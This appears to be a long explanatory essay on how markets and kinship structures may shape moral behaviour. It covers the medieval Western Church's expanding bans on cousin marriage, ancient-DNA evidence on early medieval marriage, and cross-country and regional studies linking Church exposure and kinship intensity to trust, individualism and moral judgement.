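"ln" is the natural logarithm, and income is in dollars adjusted for prices. The formula gives a fall of 32 percentage points for a country with an income of 3,000 dollars per head, 16 points at 14,000 dollars, about the sample average, and 4 points at 47,000 dollars, roughly the American level at the time. The effect changes sign only at about 69,000 dollars. Chen and Reinhart say the reversal also holds when they divide countries at 30,000 dollars, but in this formula the effect mostly fades in rich countries rather than reverses.

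Americans made up 46 per cent of the workers and Indians 36 per cent, so the comparison by income largely compares these two countries. Chen and Reinhart advise caution because other differences linked to income could explain the result. The task took 34 minutes on average, and they liken it to a priming experiment, which briefly brings one idea to mind. They do not know whether the effect would last.

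Workers in the tournament were also less likely to give to charity, though chance could explain the difference. Of these workers, 41 per cent gave 10 cents to the Red Cross or Red Crescent, compared with 51 per cent of the others. Within the tournament, 54 per cent of winners gave, compared with 32 per cent of losers. The workers had not yet learned who had won, so knowing they had lost cannot explain this gap.

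### Partners, rivals and bystanders

The studies that favour markets mostly measure different things from those that do not. The Greenland and Ethiopian research measures how people treat strangers they deal with, or whether they keep a rule when nobody is watching. In the experiments by Falk and Szech and by Ziegler and colleagues, the buyer and seller may treat each other fairly while their trade harms a third party. Learning to treat a trading partner fairly does not obviously teach concern for people whom the trade harms.

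The two sides also study different timescales. Enke argues that laboratory experiments cannot credibly answer how market exposure changes morality over the medium or long run. An hour of bargaining can bring out motives people already have, which is why Bowles would ask whether the conduct carries over to other situations. But the village studies measure conduct outside the market, so they do not show how the same people behave when a rival undercuts them.

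Enke describes a study by Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali of anti-Semitism in Germany. While the Catholic Church banned Christians from lending at interest, Jews specialised in moneylending and Christians in other work, so the two groups complemented each other. The Reformation allowed Protestants to lend, which made them competitors of Jews, and anti-Semitism then rose in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones. By contrast, Saumitra Jha found that opportunities to gain from trading with each other shaped tolerance between Hindus and Muslims in medieval India. As Enke points out, both studies observe behaviour and not the values behind it, but they suggest that a market's effect on how groups treat each other depends on whether the groups complement each other or compete.

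A direct test would measure both kinds of conduct in the same people. Researchers could ask villagers who live near a market and villagers who live far from one to play a die game, then to trade in a market like the one Ziegler and colleagues built, where each sale cancels a donation. If markets make people care more about strangers in general, the villagers near the market should refuse more of the harmful trades. If markets only make people deal more fairly, those villagers should be more honest in the die game but as willing as the others to make the harmful trades. The villages in the Democratic Republic of the Congo that receive free rides to market would be a good place to run this test, because the rides were assigned at random.

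## What did the medieval Church do to European kinship?

Researchers credit families, as well as markets, with changing how people treat strangers. In medieval Europe, the Western Church made many of the rules that families had to follow. Between the fourth and eleventh centuries it forbade marriage to more and more relatives, until the ban reached sixth cousins. It also made it harder to adopt an heir, replace a wife or choose a child's husband. Historians know these rules in detail, but they know much less about how ordinary people married before the rules were made, or how many people obeyed them. DNA from early medieval cemeteries suggests that some villagers avoided marrying their cousins long before the widest bans.

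### The first bans

The Church's earliest restrictions on marriage concerned in-laws. In many societies a widow marries her dead husband's brother, a custom called levirate marriage, which keeps her children and property in his family. The historian Anne Duggan (2014) points out in *The paradox of marriage law* that Leviticus forbids a man to marry his brother's wife, while Deuteronomy orders him to do so if the brother died childless. Schulz and colleagues count levirate marriage among the Church's earliest targets. Passmore and Watts, in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*, cite a synod at Elvira in Spain that in 305 forbade a widower to marry his wife's sister.

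Leviticus does not list first cousins among forbidden spouses, and the patriarch Jacob married one. Early Roman law forbade first cousins to marry, but that ban had lapsed by the time of the Empire. An imperial law restored it in 384. The emperor Arcadius repealed that law in 400 (Catholic Encyclopedia, New Advent) or 405 (Duggan), but the Western Church kept the ban. Church councils and secular rulers began to issue many more prohibitions around 500 (Blöcher, Vallini and colleagues 2026, *Demography and life histories across the Roman frontier in Germany 400–700 ce*).

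Popes then disagreed about how far the ban should reach. Around 600 Gregory I forbade first cousins to marry but allowed the newly converted English to marry in the fourth generation. In 732 Gregory III told the missionary Boniface that Germans should not marry relatives up to the seventh generation. Some Germans protested that Gregory I had let them marry in the fourth, and in 743 Pope Zacharias answered that Christians could not marry if they knew they were related.

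Before 874, somebody forged a letter from Gregory I to the bishop of Messina. In it, Gregory explains that he had made a temporary concession to a newly converted people, and that the ban on marrying relatives properly extends to the seventh generation. Duggan reports that a council at Douzy, in northern France, quoted the supposed correspondence in full in 874. According to Passmore and Watts, the same council banned marriage between third cousins and barred the children of incestuous marriages from inheriting.

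### Counting degrees of kinship

The number of people covered by a ban "to the seventh degree" depends on how one counts degrees. In this family, Bruno and Clara are brother and sister, Dora and Emil are first cousins, and Franz and Greta are second cousins.

```
              Ada
         ┌─────┴─────┐
       Bruno       Clara
         │           │
       Dora        Emil
         │           │
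       Franz       Greta
```

Roman lawyers counted every step on the path between two people. From Franz up to Ada is three steps, and from Ada down to Greta is three more, so Franz and Greta are related in the sixth degree. The Church later adopted a method that counts only the steps down from the common ancestor, which puts them in the third degree. If the two sides of the family are unequal, the degree is the number of steps on the longer side (Szuromi 2003, *A Turning Point in the History of the General Councils*). Franz and his great-aunt Clara are therefore also related in the third degree, although in the Roman count they are in the fourth.

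Seven degrees reach just beyond second cousins by the Roman count but extend to sixth cousins by the Church's, a far larger group. If every couple has two children, who all marry and have two children of their own, a woman has four first cousins, two from an uncle or aunt on each side. Each further step multiplies the number by four, since she has twice as many pairs of ancestors and each pair has twice as many descendants. She therefore has 16 second cousins, 64 third cousins and 4,096 sixth cousins.

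| Ban reaches | Roman degree | Church degree | Cousins banned in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cousins | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Second cousins | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| Third cousins | 8 | 4 | 84 |
| Sixth cousins | 14 | 7 | 5,460 |

If half of these cousins are men, a ban to the seventh Church degree rules out 2,730 possible husbands. The actual number would be smaller, because the same person is often a cousin through more than one line of descent.

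The Church's ban on marriage between sixth cousins owed a good deal to a forged letter and misread diagrams. Isidore of Seville drew the diagrams of family relationships in the seventh century, based on Roman law, and did not connect them with incest. Burchard of Worms, a bishop who died in 1025, put them in the incest section of his collection of Church law and treated them as a table of forbidden marriages. He also counted degrees of kinship down from the common ancestor, which, as Duggan shows, greatly extended the ban. His collection became the most widely distributed of the century. In 1059 Pope Nicholas II ordered bishops to separate anyone who had married within the seventh degree, and to excommunicate those who refused, according to the University of Oregon's *Late Medieval Canon Law on Marriage*. Four years later Alexander II sided with Burchard's followers against lawyers in Lombardy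 who had trained in Roman law.

The Church also forbade marriages between people with no common ancestor. It treated in-laws much like blood relatives, and it recognised spiritual kinship, which baptism created. A godfather could not marry his godchild or the child's mother, and his own children could not marry the child. A man and a woman who sponsored the same baby could not marry each other, and in some regions their children could not marry each other either.

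In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, a meeting of bishops under Pope Innocent III, cut the ban on marrying relatives to the fourth degree, which meant third cousins. The bishops wrote that people could not generally observe the ban in more distant degrees "without grave inconvenience" (translation from IntraText's *Lateran IV*). They added that four was a fitting number because the body has four humours. They also lifted the bans on marrying more distant in-laws. In another decree they admitted that courts had relied on hearsay, because nobody lives long enough to witness seven generations, and that this had endangered lawful marriages.

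The Eastern Church, based in Constantinople, went less far than the Western Church. The emperor Justinian's sixth-century law code allowed first cousins to marry. A synod in 692 condemned such marriages, and according to the canon lawyer Balsamon the ban also covered second cousins. Schulz and colleagues write that the Eastern Church never endorsed the West's broad bans on cousin marriage, adopted many of the other policies slowly and had little enthusiasm for enforcing them. Both Churches therefore formally forbade first cousins to marry, and they differed mainly over distant cousins and enforcement.

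### Consent, heirs and second marriages

Other rules limited what a family could do to continue its line. If couples have on average one son who survives to adulthood, and the number varies only by chance, about 37 per cent of couples will have no surviving son (e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37). In a society with intensive kinship, a man without a son might adopt a nephew, take a second wife or recognise a concubine's child as his heir. The Western Church opposed all three, and Schulz and colleagues argue that many lineages died out as a result.

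They also list remarriage among the practices that the Church eliminated, but this goes too far. Churchmen honoured widows who stayed single and thought remarriage morally doubtful, but they knew that widows remarried, since one of the bans that the bishops lifted in 1215 concerned the children of a woman's second marriage. The pressure on divorce was more direct, because the Church increasingly claimed the right to judge marriages itself. Kinship could still offer a way out of a marriage, because opponents could claim, truthfully or not, that the couple were related. Duggan describes a case of 1178 in which a man's rivals attacked his mother's marriage after her death. Pope Alexander III thought it strange that nobody had objected while she was alive.

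The rules on consent directly weakened parents' control over their children's marriages. Under Alexander III, pope from 1159 to 1181, a couple who freely promised to marry and then had sex were married for life. They needed no dowry, no ceremony and no approval from either family, according to the University of Oregon's *Canon Law on Marriage*. A daughter could marry without her father's knowledge, even if he had promised her to a business partner's son. But secret marriages made it hard to find out whether a couple were cousins, so the council of 1215 banned them and told priests to announce weddings in church beforehand. According to Schulz and colleagues, the Church also often required newly married couples to set up their own households.

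### Land, piety and accident

The anthropologist Jack Goody offered an economic explanation for all these rules in *The Development of the Family and Marriage in Europe* (1983). According to Cambridge University Press's summary, the early Church had to provide for people who had left their relatives for a religious life, and it regulated marriage so that wealth would pass from families to the Church. A childless widow who could not marry her brother-in-law, or a man without sons who could not adopt, was more likely to leave land to a monastery.

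Goody's explanation fits some of the rules better than others. Bans on adoption and concubinage leave people without heirs, but a man who may not marry his cousin can marry a neighbour and have just as many children. Kings also issued marriage bans, although they had little to gain from land passing to the Church. Joseph Henrich estimates that the Church owned about a third of the land in Europe by 1200. That is consistent with Goody's account, but also with people simply giving land in the hope of salvation. It is also odd that the bishops narrowed the marriage bans so sharply in 1215 if the bans were mainly a way to get land.

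Others emphasise religion. *The Medieval Sources of the West's Peculiar Psychology and Particular Prosperity*, a review in Church Life Journal of Henrich's book *The WEIRDest People in the World*, treats the rules as part of a deliberate campaign against paganism, in which family, politics and worship were bound together. Henrich is unsure of the motive but leans towards the view that the Church stumbled on the combination of rules. The history of the widest ban, which extended to the seventh degree of kinship, supports him at least on that rule. Even the churchmen who collected the laws justified them in different ways. Christof Rolker, in *Two models of incest* (2016), notes that these collectors wrote of God's wrath while bishops and popes calmly negotiated exceptions. The collectors also used one legal category for sex between father and daughter, the abduction of nuns and marriage between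 distant cousins.

Henrich focuses more on the effects of the Church's rules than on why it made them. On his account, these rules, which he calls the Marriage and Family Program, slowly broke up Europe's clans and tribes between about 400 and 1200. People had to look far away for a spouse, so families from different tribes became in-laws, and a shared Christian identity made such marriages easier. Without clans to protect them, people joined guilds, monasteries and towns, where they had to cooperate with non-relatives. Henrich argues that this changed how they thought. Popes, kings, forgers and compilers, who often disagreed, shaped the rules over more than 800 years, so the rules were less of a single plan than the word "Program" suggests.

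None of these people seems to have set out to make Europeans more individualistic or more trusting of strangers. The bishops of 1215 gave practical reasons, such as the danger that unenforceable rules posed to souls. Augustine, the bishop of Hippo in North Africa, came closer when he argued in *The City of God*, in the early fifth century, that marrying outside the family is good because it spreads ties of affection among more people. But he wanted to join more families together, not to have people treat strangers and relatives alike. If the rules did change how Europeans think, that was probably a side effect.

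### Kinship before the bans

The Church can only have broken up intensive kinship where it already existed. Schulz and colleagues write that before the Church acted, most European populations had clans, cousin marriage, polygamy and jointly owned property, like other farming societies. Goody held that marriage to close kin had been the norm. In 1984 the historians Brent Shaw and Richard Saller challenged this for Rome in *Close-kin Marriage in Roman Society?*, finding that aristocrats seldom married their cousins in the centuries before Christianity became influential.

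Passmore and Watts accept that marriage between the children of two brothers or two sisters was rare in the Roman aristocracy before 300, but do not find this very informative, because such marriages are uncommon almost everywhere outside Arabic societies and aristocrats were a tiny part of the population. Practice may also have varied across the Empire. Thonemann (2017), in *Close-kin marriage in Roman Anatolia*, describes a continuing dispute about whether any part of the Roman world preferred such marriages. Monogamy was probably much older than the Church. Passmore and Watts cite reconstructions from languages and genes that suggest it was common in Europe from at least the Neolithic. They suggest that the Church's decrees may have resulted from changes already under way, or reinforced them.

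The best new evidence comes from 221 early medieval genomes that Blöcher and colleagues sequenced, mostly from village cemeteries in southern Germany. They reconstructed family trees at two of the cemeteries, Altheim and Büttelborn. Couples who had children together shared no long stretches of DNA, so none were second cousins or closer relatives. The researchers identified 68 probable couples who had children only with each other, and only five people who had children with more than one partner. All five could have remarried after a partner's death. The team found no sign of levirate marriage. People buried parents and children close together, but distant kinship had little influence on where they buried their dead.

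These villagers lived in the fifth to seventh centuries, hundreds of years before the ban on marrying sixth cousins. Blöcher and colleagues conclude that they were continuing late Roman customs, which Christianity reinforced. Their evidence cannot separate the two influences, because Christian symbols appear in some graves of the region by the end of the fifth century and councils were already banning close-kin marriage. The region had been Roman, so its villages are a poor guide to places that Rome never ruled. DNA also cannot show whether a woman was a wife or a concubine, or how much people relied on an uncle.

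People avoided having children with cousins before Christianity. Ringbauer, Novembre and Steinrücken (2021), in *Parental relatedness through time revealed by runs of homozygosity in ancient DNA*, analysed 1,785 people who lived over the past 45,000 years. The child of related parents inherits identical stretches of DNA from both, and these are longer when the parents are more closely related. Only 54 people, or 3 per cent, had enough long stretches to suggest closely related parents, according to *High levels of consanguinity in a child from Paquimé, Chihuahua, Mexico*. Ringbauer and colleagues conclude that first cousins seldom had children together in most ancient populations.

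A society can avoid cousin marriage and still have intensive kinship. The Avars, who came from the steppe and settled in the Carpathian Basin after 567, traced descent strictly through men. Widows often had children with their husbands' relatives (levirate unions), and many people had children with several partners. Yet *Network of large pedigrees reveals social practices of Avar communities* reports no marriages between close kin, which suggests that families kept a detailed memory of their ancestors. Because the Avars already avoided such marriages, a ban on cousin marriage would have changed little for them, though a ban on levirate marriage might have changed a great deal.

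Evidence on Germanic and Celtic peoples is thinner. *Marriage Dynamics in Bilateral Kinship Systems*, drawing on Goody, describes Germanic custom as allowing and even preferring marriage between close relatives. *Ancient DNA connects large-scale migration with the spread of Slavs* reports that people in eastern Germany before Slavic settlement were buried in small family groups, with an average of 1.2 close relatives in the same cemetery. After Slavic settlement the figure rose to 6.4, in large families organised through the male line. Clans may still have existed before then, because families that moved often would also leave small groups of graves. For the Celtic world, Blöcher and colleagues cite genetic work on Iron Age Britain, where people avoided incest. In one southwestern society there, husbands moved to their wives' communities, which does not fit the picture of a Europe of male-line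 clans.

### Exceptions and enforcement

The historians Brian Connolly, Hans Hummer and Sara McDougall, writing in the American Historical Association's magazine Perspectives on History (2020), called the work of Schulz and colleagues promising but objected that the early medieval Church was too weak to transform marriage by decree. In their view there was never one set of rules, and people bent and broke those that existed. Records of actual marriages mostly concern nobles and royals, many of whom kept marrying close kin. The powerful did give up having several wives at once, but often had a series of marriages and affairs instead.

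Exceptions to the Church's limits on marrying relatives were common even when papal power was growing. Duggan reports that Alexander III let Greenlanders marry in the fifth, sixth and seventh degrees until this was no longer necessary, presumably because there were so few people to choose from. He also made temporary exceptions for Sweden and part of Croatia. In 1166 he allowed Geoffrey, a son of the English king, to marry Constance of Brittany, his second cousin. Alexander told the bishop of Poitiers to leave existing marriages in the third or fourth degree alone unless the relationship was public and notorious. In his letters he used "incest" only for close relatives, including first cousins. In practice, the Church held many couples to a much looser limit than the official one.

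Duggan thinks families probably could not trace cousins beyond three or four generations, so peasants could seldom have applied the widest ban even if they had wanted to. The ban to the fourth degree was already demanding. Blöcher and colleagues estimate that at most about 70 people of one generation lived in Altheim, so a woman had roughly 35 men of her own age to choose from. In the two-child example, she would have had 42 male cousins within the fourth degree. Unless many of them lived elsewhere, she would have had to marry an outsider, which is the effect Henrich's theory requires.

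Some villagers did marry their relatives. *Five centuries of consanguinity, isolation, health, and conflict in Las Gobas* describes a medieval cemetery in northern Spain where DNA shows that four people, three of them from its earlier phase, had closely related parents. These cases come from one isolated community, but together with the villages in southern Germany they suggest that marriage practices varied from place to place. Connolly and colleagues correctly noted in 2020 that almost no evidence existed on how ordinary people married. Cemeteries now provide some for the centuries before 700, but there is still very little for 1059 to 1215, when the bans were widest.

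Cousin marriage later returned among the better-off. Many Protestant societies dropped the ban, and the essay in Perspectives on History cites historians who found very high rates of cousin marriage in Europe between 1750 and 1850. They link these rates to families' economic strategies under capitalism. Charles Darwin married his first cousin Emma Wedgwood in 1839. By some estimates, up to a tenth of marriages between white people in the American South before the Civil War were between first or second cousins, and wealthy planters used such marriages to keep property together. *Close Marriage* (2013) quotes David Sabean and his colleagues, who found that nineteenth-century families renewed their alliances through cousin marriage over many generations. These families lived in the countries that the Church is supposed to have freed from intensive kinship, so any effect it had on elite marriage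 was reversible.

### Households by 1500

Schulz and colleagues write that by 1500, and centuries earlier in some regions, couples in much of Europe were monogamous, married late, set up their own homes and traced descent through both parents. Some of these features had appeared long before. At Altheim and Büttelborn, people already lived mainly in small families, though most women moved to their husband's community. Family lines continued through sons in 29 cases and through daughters in 11, which suggests a preference for sons but not a strict male-line clan. Roman law had for centuries been strengthening daughters' inheritance rights.

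Late marriage seems to have developed after the early ninth century. Blöcher and colleagues cite a study of more than 1,000 peasants in Provence in 813–814, where girls and boys became eligible to marry at about 12 and women married earlier than men. If northwestern Europeans were marrying late by 1500, the custom developed during the intervening seven centuries, while the Church was enforcing its rules but also while towns and wage work were growing. Passmore and Watts note that in modern societies kin ties often weaken as markets grow, because people move for work and can support themselves on wages. Henrich argues that in Europe kin ties weakened before impersonal markets arose.

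Household size is a poor measure of how much people depend on their relatives, because small families in farming societies around the world usually live within wider networks of kin. At Altheim, about two thirds of ten-year-olds had a living grandparent, and a couple in their own house might have had parents, brothers and cousins nearby.

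## Do kinship and Church history predict how people think today?

Countries with more centuries under the medieval Western Church, or with less intensive kinship, tend to score higher today on individualism and on trust and fairness towards strangers. These links are strong across countries but much weaker, though mostly still present, across regions of one country or among immigrants' children who grew up in the same place. Kinship intensity also correlates with differences in morality, including how much people care whether a harm was an accident.

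### How family networks could shape moral habits

If a man in a clan village sells his cousin's brother-in-law a lame ox, everyone whose help he needs at harvest will know by evening, because the two have a dozen relatives in common. People there benefit from being loyal, obeying the elders who arrange marriages and divide the land, and knowing exactly what each relative is owed. He risks much less by cheating a passing stranger, who knows nobody in the village.

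A woman who moves to a town where she has no family needs a landlord, an employer and customers, none of whom know her father or each other. Nobody can judge her by her relatives, so she benefits from a reputation for treating everyone alike and for behaving the same way at work as at home.

Schulz and colleagues argue that people's motives, emotions and habits of thought adapt to the kind of family network they grow up in. On this theory, dense networks encourage conformity, obedience, favouritism towards relatives and close attention to relationships, while loose ones encourage independence, analytical thinking and rules that apply to everybody. The theory does not imply that either is better. In *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019), a Harvard press release, the economist Jonathan Beauchamp, one of the team, says that there are trade-offs, since a tight family provides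 a financial safety net, for example.

The theory makes three testable predictions: longer exposure to the Western Church should be associated with less intensive kinship, less intensive kinship should be associated with a more individualistic and impartial psychology, and longer exposure should therefore be associated with that psychology too.

### Centuries of exposure and 24 outcomes

Schulz and colleagues measured a country's exposure by counting the centuries before 1500 that its population spent under the Western or the Eastern Church, then adjusting for later migration. If half of a country's people descend from a region that spent 900 years under the Western Church and half from regions it never reached, the country scores 450 years. The United States can therefore have a long exposure even though the medieval Church was never there. The count stops at 1500 partly because the Church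 was most concerned with marriage between relatives before then, and partly because the available migration data start there.

Within Europe, they measured exposure to the Church using bishoprics, its administrative centres. They divided the map into cells of about 14 by 7 kilometres at the latitude of Stockholm. For each half-century from 550 to 1500, they recorded whether a cell had a bishopric within 100 kilometres, which was two or three days' travel. A region's exposure is the average over its cells and over time, so a region whose only bishopric dates from about 1025 counts as exposed for half the period. This measures whether a bishop was nearby, but it doesn't measure whether people obeyed him.

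The researchers measured kinship with the Kinship Intensity Index and rates of cousin marriage. To get each country's index, they used family trees of languages to match the peoples in the Ethnographic Atlas to 7,651 language groups, then averaged the groups in each country, weighted by population. For regions of Italy, Spain and France, they took rates of first-cousin marriage from requests for the pope's permission to marry. They added present-day rates from Turkey, which was never under the Western Church.

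The 24 psychological outcomes all came from existing data and cover individualism and independence, conformity and obedience, and impersonal prosociality. Many are survey answers, for example on whether children should learn obedience. Others are tasks. In one, people say whether a rabbit belongs with a dog, which is in the same category, or with a carrot, which it eats. Choosing the dog counts as analytical and choosing the carrot as relational. In another, named after the psychologist Solomon Asch, students judge which of several lines is longest after hearing planted fellow students all give the same wrong answer. At least 97 per cent answer correctly when alone, so the errors measure conformity.

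A few outcomes measure behavior outside the laboratory, including the number of voluntary, unpaid blood donations and the number of parking tickets that each country's United Nations diplomats left unpaid in New York while they had diplomatic immunity. Since nobody could make the diplomats pay, those who did were probably following a norm from home.

Schulz and colleagues say they chose the outcomes before running their analyses, which limits their ability to pick ones that favor their hypothesis. They measured each of the 17 outcomes that vary by country in standard deviations and averaged them into a single scale, on which higher scores mean more individualism and impartiality.

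### Comparing countries

The rank correlation between Western Church exposure and this scale is 0.63. A rank correlation is 1 if the countries come in the same order on both measures, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The table gives the rank correlations for some of the separate outcomes.

| Outcome | Western Church exposure | Kinship Intensity Index | Cousin marriage rate |
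|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.61 | −0.26 | −0.47 |
| Would lie in court for a friend | −0.69 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| High claims in the die-roll task | −0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Unpaid parking tickets per diplomat | −0.47 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Blood donations | 0.55 | −0.40 | −0.57 |
| Trust in outsiders relative to insiders | 0.57 | −0.40 | −0.51 |
| Importance of proper behaviour | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.06 |

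Every outcome varies as the theory predicts except the importance people attach to behaving properly, which is unrelated to anything in the table. Some of the other correlations come from few countries, with 23 in the die-roll data and 16 in the Asch data, compared with 149 in the parking data. The 17 outcomes are also highly correlated with each other, so they amount to far fewer than 17 independent tests.

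Geography could produce such patterns, so Schulz and colleagues also controlled for how well the land suits farming, distance from the equator, distance to waterways and ruggedness. They did this for the ten outcomes with data from at least 40 countries, leaving out proper behaviour, which had shown no link to control for. An extra 500 years of exposure still predicts a difference of 0.80 to 1.15 standard deviations on four outcomes:

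- embeddedness, a commitment to stable relationships and the existing social order (lower)
- the importance of tradition (lower)
- the importance of creativity and doing things one's own way (higher)
- trust in outsiders relative to insiders (higher)

The coefficients in their own table imply a top figure closer to 1.05 than 1.15, but the differences are large either way. An extra 500 years also predicts about 14 more blood donations a year per 1,000 people.

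Some other results disappear once geography is controlled for. One is the link between Church exposure and teaching children obedience. All the links with the Eastern Church also disappear, and Schulz and colleagues take this as support for their emphasis on the West's stricter marriage rules, although fewer countries were under the Eastern Church and the estimates are less precise. They report that the main results generally survive controls for disease, religion and continent, among other things, but say that the effect of controlling for irrigation potential needs separate discussion.

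Longer exposure to the Church also predicts less intensive kinship. An extra 500 years of exposure is associated with a 1.2 standard deviation lower Kinship Intensity Index and a 91 per cent lower rate of cousin marriage. By that estimate, a country where 20 per cent of marriages would otherwise be between cousins would have fewer than 2 per cent.

Countries with long exposure to the Western Church are also mostly rich, with effective governments and courts. Any of these could make it safer to trust a stranger. Schulz and colleagues accept that this is a problem for comparisons between countries, so they turned to differences within countries.

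### Regions of Europe

The European Social Survey asks people about trust, fairness, conformity and independence. Schulz and colleagues linked the answers of more than 200,000 respondents in 440 regions of 36 countries to how long their region had been exposed to the Church. They compared each region only with others in the same country. Regions with longer exposure scored higher on independence, trust and expecting fair treatment, and lower on conformity.

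The differences are small. An extra thousand years with a bishopric nearby predicts a shift of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The measure covers only 950 years, so regions that always had a bishopric nearby should differ from those that never did by no more than about this much. Schulz and colleagues consider the effects large, given that all of Europe was Christian by 1500.

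The estimates for countries look many times larger, partly because of the units. Suppose individuals typically differ from the average by 1 point on a trust scale, and country averages by only 0.3. A rise of 0.1 points is then a tenth of a standard deviation among individuals but a third of one among countries. The trust questions in the two comparisons also differ. But some of the gap is probably real, because comparing regions of one country removes the effects of national wealth, law and schooling, which may be mistaken for effects of the Church when countries are compared.

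The regional pattern is quite stable. Schulz and colleagues added controls for income, education, Roman roads, medieval universities and monasteries, and population density in the year 500. Across 40 versions of the analysis, every estimate had the predicted sign and 34 were statistically significant. The result also held among the 191 regions of formerly socialist countries alone, and when they measured exposure by whether a region had belonged to Charlemagne's empire in 814. Controlling for how religious people are today did not shrink the estimates, so modern churchgoing does not seem to explain the pattern.

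Comparisons of cousin marriage between regions are less secure because the data cover only Italy, Spain, France and Turkey. Regions with more cousin marriage had less trust, lower expectations of fair treatment and more conformity. Most of these links remained significant within countries, but the link with independence did not. Church exposure accounts for about 77 per cent of the variation in cousin marriage between regions of the four countries, but only 41 per cent when Turkey is excluded.

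Data from 92 Italian provinces show differences within a single country. The average province collects about 28 bags of donated blood for every 1,000 people, and a province with twice as much cousin marriage collects about 8 fewer. In the provinces with the most cousin marriage, fewer than 30 per cent of households use cheques, and families hold about 40 per cent of their financial wealth in cash. In provinces with almost none, more than 60 per cent use cheques and the share in cash is below 15 per cent. Families in provinces with more cousin marriage also borrow more from relatives and friends.

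Southern Italy is poorer and has more cousin marriage, but the result for blood donation holds after controlling for schooling and for the borders of the old kingdoms of Naples and Sicily. The use of cheques and cash is harder to interpret, because a family may keep its money at home either because it distrusts strangers or because the nearest bank is far away and has treated people badly.

### Tight kinship and moral values

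These outcomes mostly concern trust, conformity and honesty. Enke (2019), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, asked whether kinship also goes with different ideas of right and wrong. This is the same Benjamin Enke who later studied markets in folktales. His index of kinship tightness averages four yes-or-no features of a people in the Ethnographic Atlas:

- families live in extended households
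- married couples live with the husband's or the wife's group
- people trace descent through one side only
- clans live together in their own part of a settlement

A people with three of the four traits has a score of 0.75. The index omits cousin marriage and polygamy, so it reflects clans and households more than the practices the Church banned.

Enke's model explains why tight families might do without universal values. Two people can cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns x. A cheat who meets a cooperator earns x + w, and the cooperator loses w. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Whatever they do, both also gain more the more distantly related they are, because people from different backgrounds have more to exchange. Family distance, d, runs from 0 to 1. People value a relative's earnings at a fraction γ of their own, and value anyone else's at:

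weight = γ × [1 − d × (1 − θ)]

θ measures universalism. At θ = 1, concern for others doesn't depend on distance, and at θ = 0 it fades quickly with distance. Whatever the other person does, cooperating lowers a person's own payoff by w and raises the other person's by x + w. People therefore cooperate when the weight they put on the other person's payoff is at least w / (x + w).

If x = 10, w = 5 and γ = 0.5, the weight must be at least a third. Without universal values, people cooperate with non-relatives up to a distance of 0.33. In a loose society, where nobody counts as extended family, cooperation stops there. In a tight society, where everyone within 0.4 counts as family, it extends to 0.4, so the tight society starts out ahead. If parents can raise θ to 0.25 by teaching their children, both societies would cooperate up to 0.44. The loose society would gain 0.11 and the tight one only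 0.04, so parents in the loose society have more reason to make the effort. If they continue until θ reaches two thirds, their descendants will cooperate with everybody and be ready when new technology makes dealing with distant strangers more profitable.

Enke interprets the teaching as raising children to believe in a moralising god, one who punishes wrongdoing. He then checked the model against the Atlas. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between a people with none of the four features and a people with all four. The basic estimates control for how much a people relies on hunting and gathering, because hunter-gatherers tend to have loose kinship.

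| Measure | Peoples | Basic estimate | With further controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence more acceptable against outsiders than insiders | 61 | 1.27 | 1.13 |
| Loyalty to the local community | 83 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Belief in a moralising god | 776 | −0.77 | −0.41 |
| Length of the taboo on sex after childbirth | 371 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Government above the local level | 1,156 | −0.39 | −0.26 |
| Government at village level | 1,151 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

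The further controls hardly change the results for loyalty and violence, but there they account only for when ethnographers observed each people. The last column compares peoples within the same present-day country for gods and government, and within the same continent for the taboo. The results for belief in a moralising god and for the taboo, which Enke uses as a measure of disgust and purity, change much more with these controls.

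Enke found similar patterns today. People whose ancestors had tight kinship put more trust in insiders relative to outsiders, and care more about loyalty and purity relative to fairness and individual rights. They report stronger shame relative to guilt, and prefer taking revenge themselves to punishing on behalf of others. To compare trust between ethnic groups in the same country, he matched 45,958 people from 111 groups to their ancestors. The religious pattern reverses, as the model predicts, with people from loose-kinship societies now less likely to say that they believe in hell. Enke calls this evidence suggestive.

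An earlier draft, *Kinship Systems, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Culture* (Enke, 2018), used a broader index that included cousin marriage and polygamy. Enke found that in countries with tighter kinship, people search Google relatively more often for "shame" than for "guilt", after allowing for language, and firms give more management jobs to relatives. Enke explicitly refrains from causal claims in the draft, and accepts in the published paper that moral values may also influence how families are organised.

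Enke and, separately, Schulz and colleagues reached compatible results. Both used the Ethnographic Atlas and many of the same surveys and experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different data.

### Accidents and intentions

Among the Nivkh, hunter-gatherers of eastern Siberia, a victim's clan had to avenge a killing even if the death was an accident. The avengers could kill the person responsible or another male of the killer's clan. This seems unjust to most Western readers because they judge people largely by their intentions. American students, for example, judge a failed attempt to harm someone more harshly than accidental harm.

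Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, trace part of this difference to kinship. They first coded anthropologists' descriptions of many societies and found that strict liability, which punishes harm with little regard for intention, was common around the world. They then expanded a data set that Barrett and others had collected from 321 people in ten societies. Participants heard short stories about physical harm, poisoning, theft and broken food taboos, and judged the person who committed each act.

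People in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave intentions a lot of weight. Herders in Namibia and villagers in Fiji mostly judged deliberate and unintended harms equally bad. The other six societies fell in between. Curtin and colleagues report that kinship intensity explains a substantial part of the variation between the ten societies in three kinds of moral judgement.

They propose three reasons. Where family ties are hard to leave, judging acts by their outcomes may help keep the peace within the group. People may also care less about the motives of strangers than of relatives, and intensive kinship may widen that gap. Finally, working out someone's motives takes effort, which may not be worthwhile where everyone already knows everyone's family and obligations.

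Suppose a good partner is worth 50 dollars and working out people's motives takes attention worth 2 dollars. In a clan village, people know enough about each other to choose a good partner 90 per cent of the time, and studying motives raises this to 92 per cent. The gain is 0.02 × 50 = 1 dollar, which is less than the attention is worth. In a city, studying motives might raise the chance from 60 to 75 per cent. The gain is then 0.15 × 50 = 7.50 dollars, so a person who considers intentions does better.

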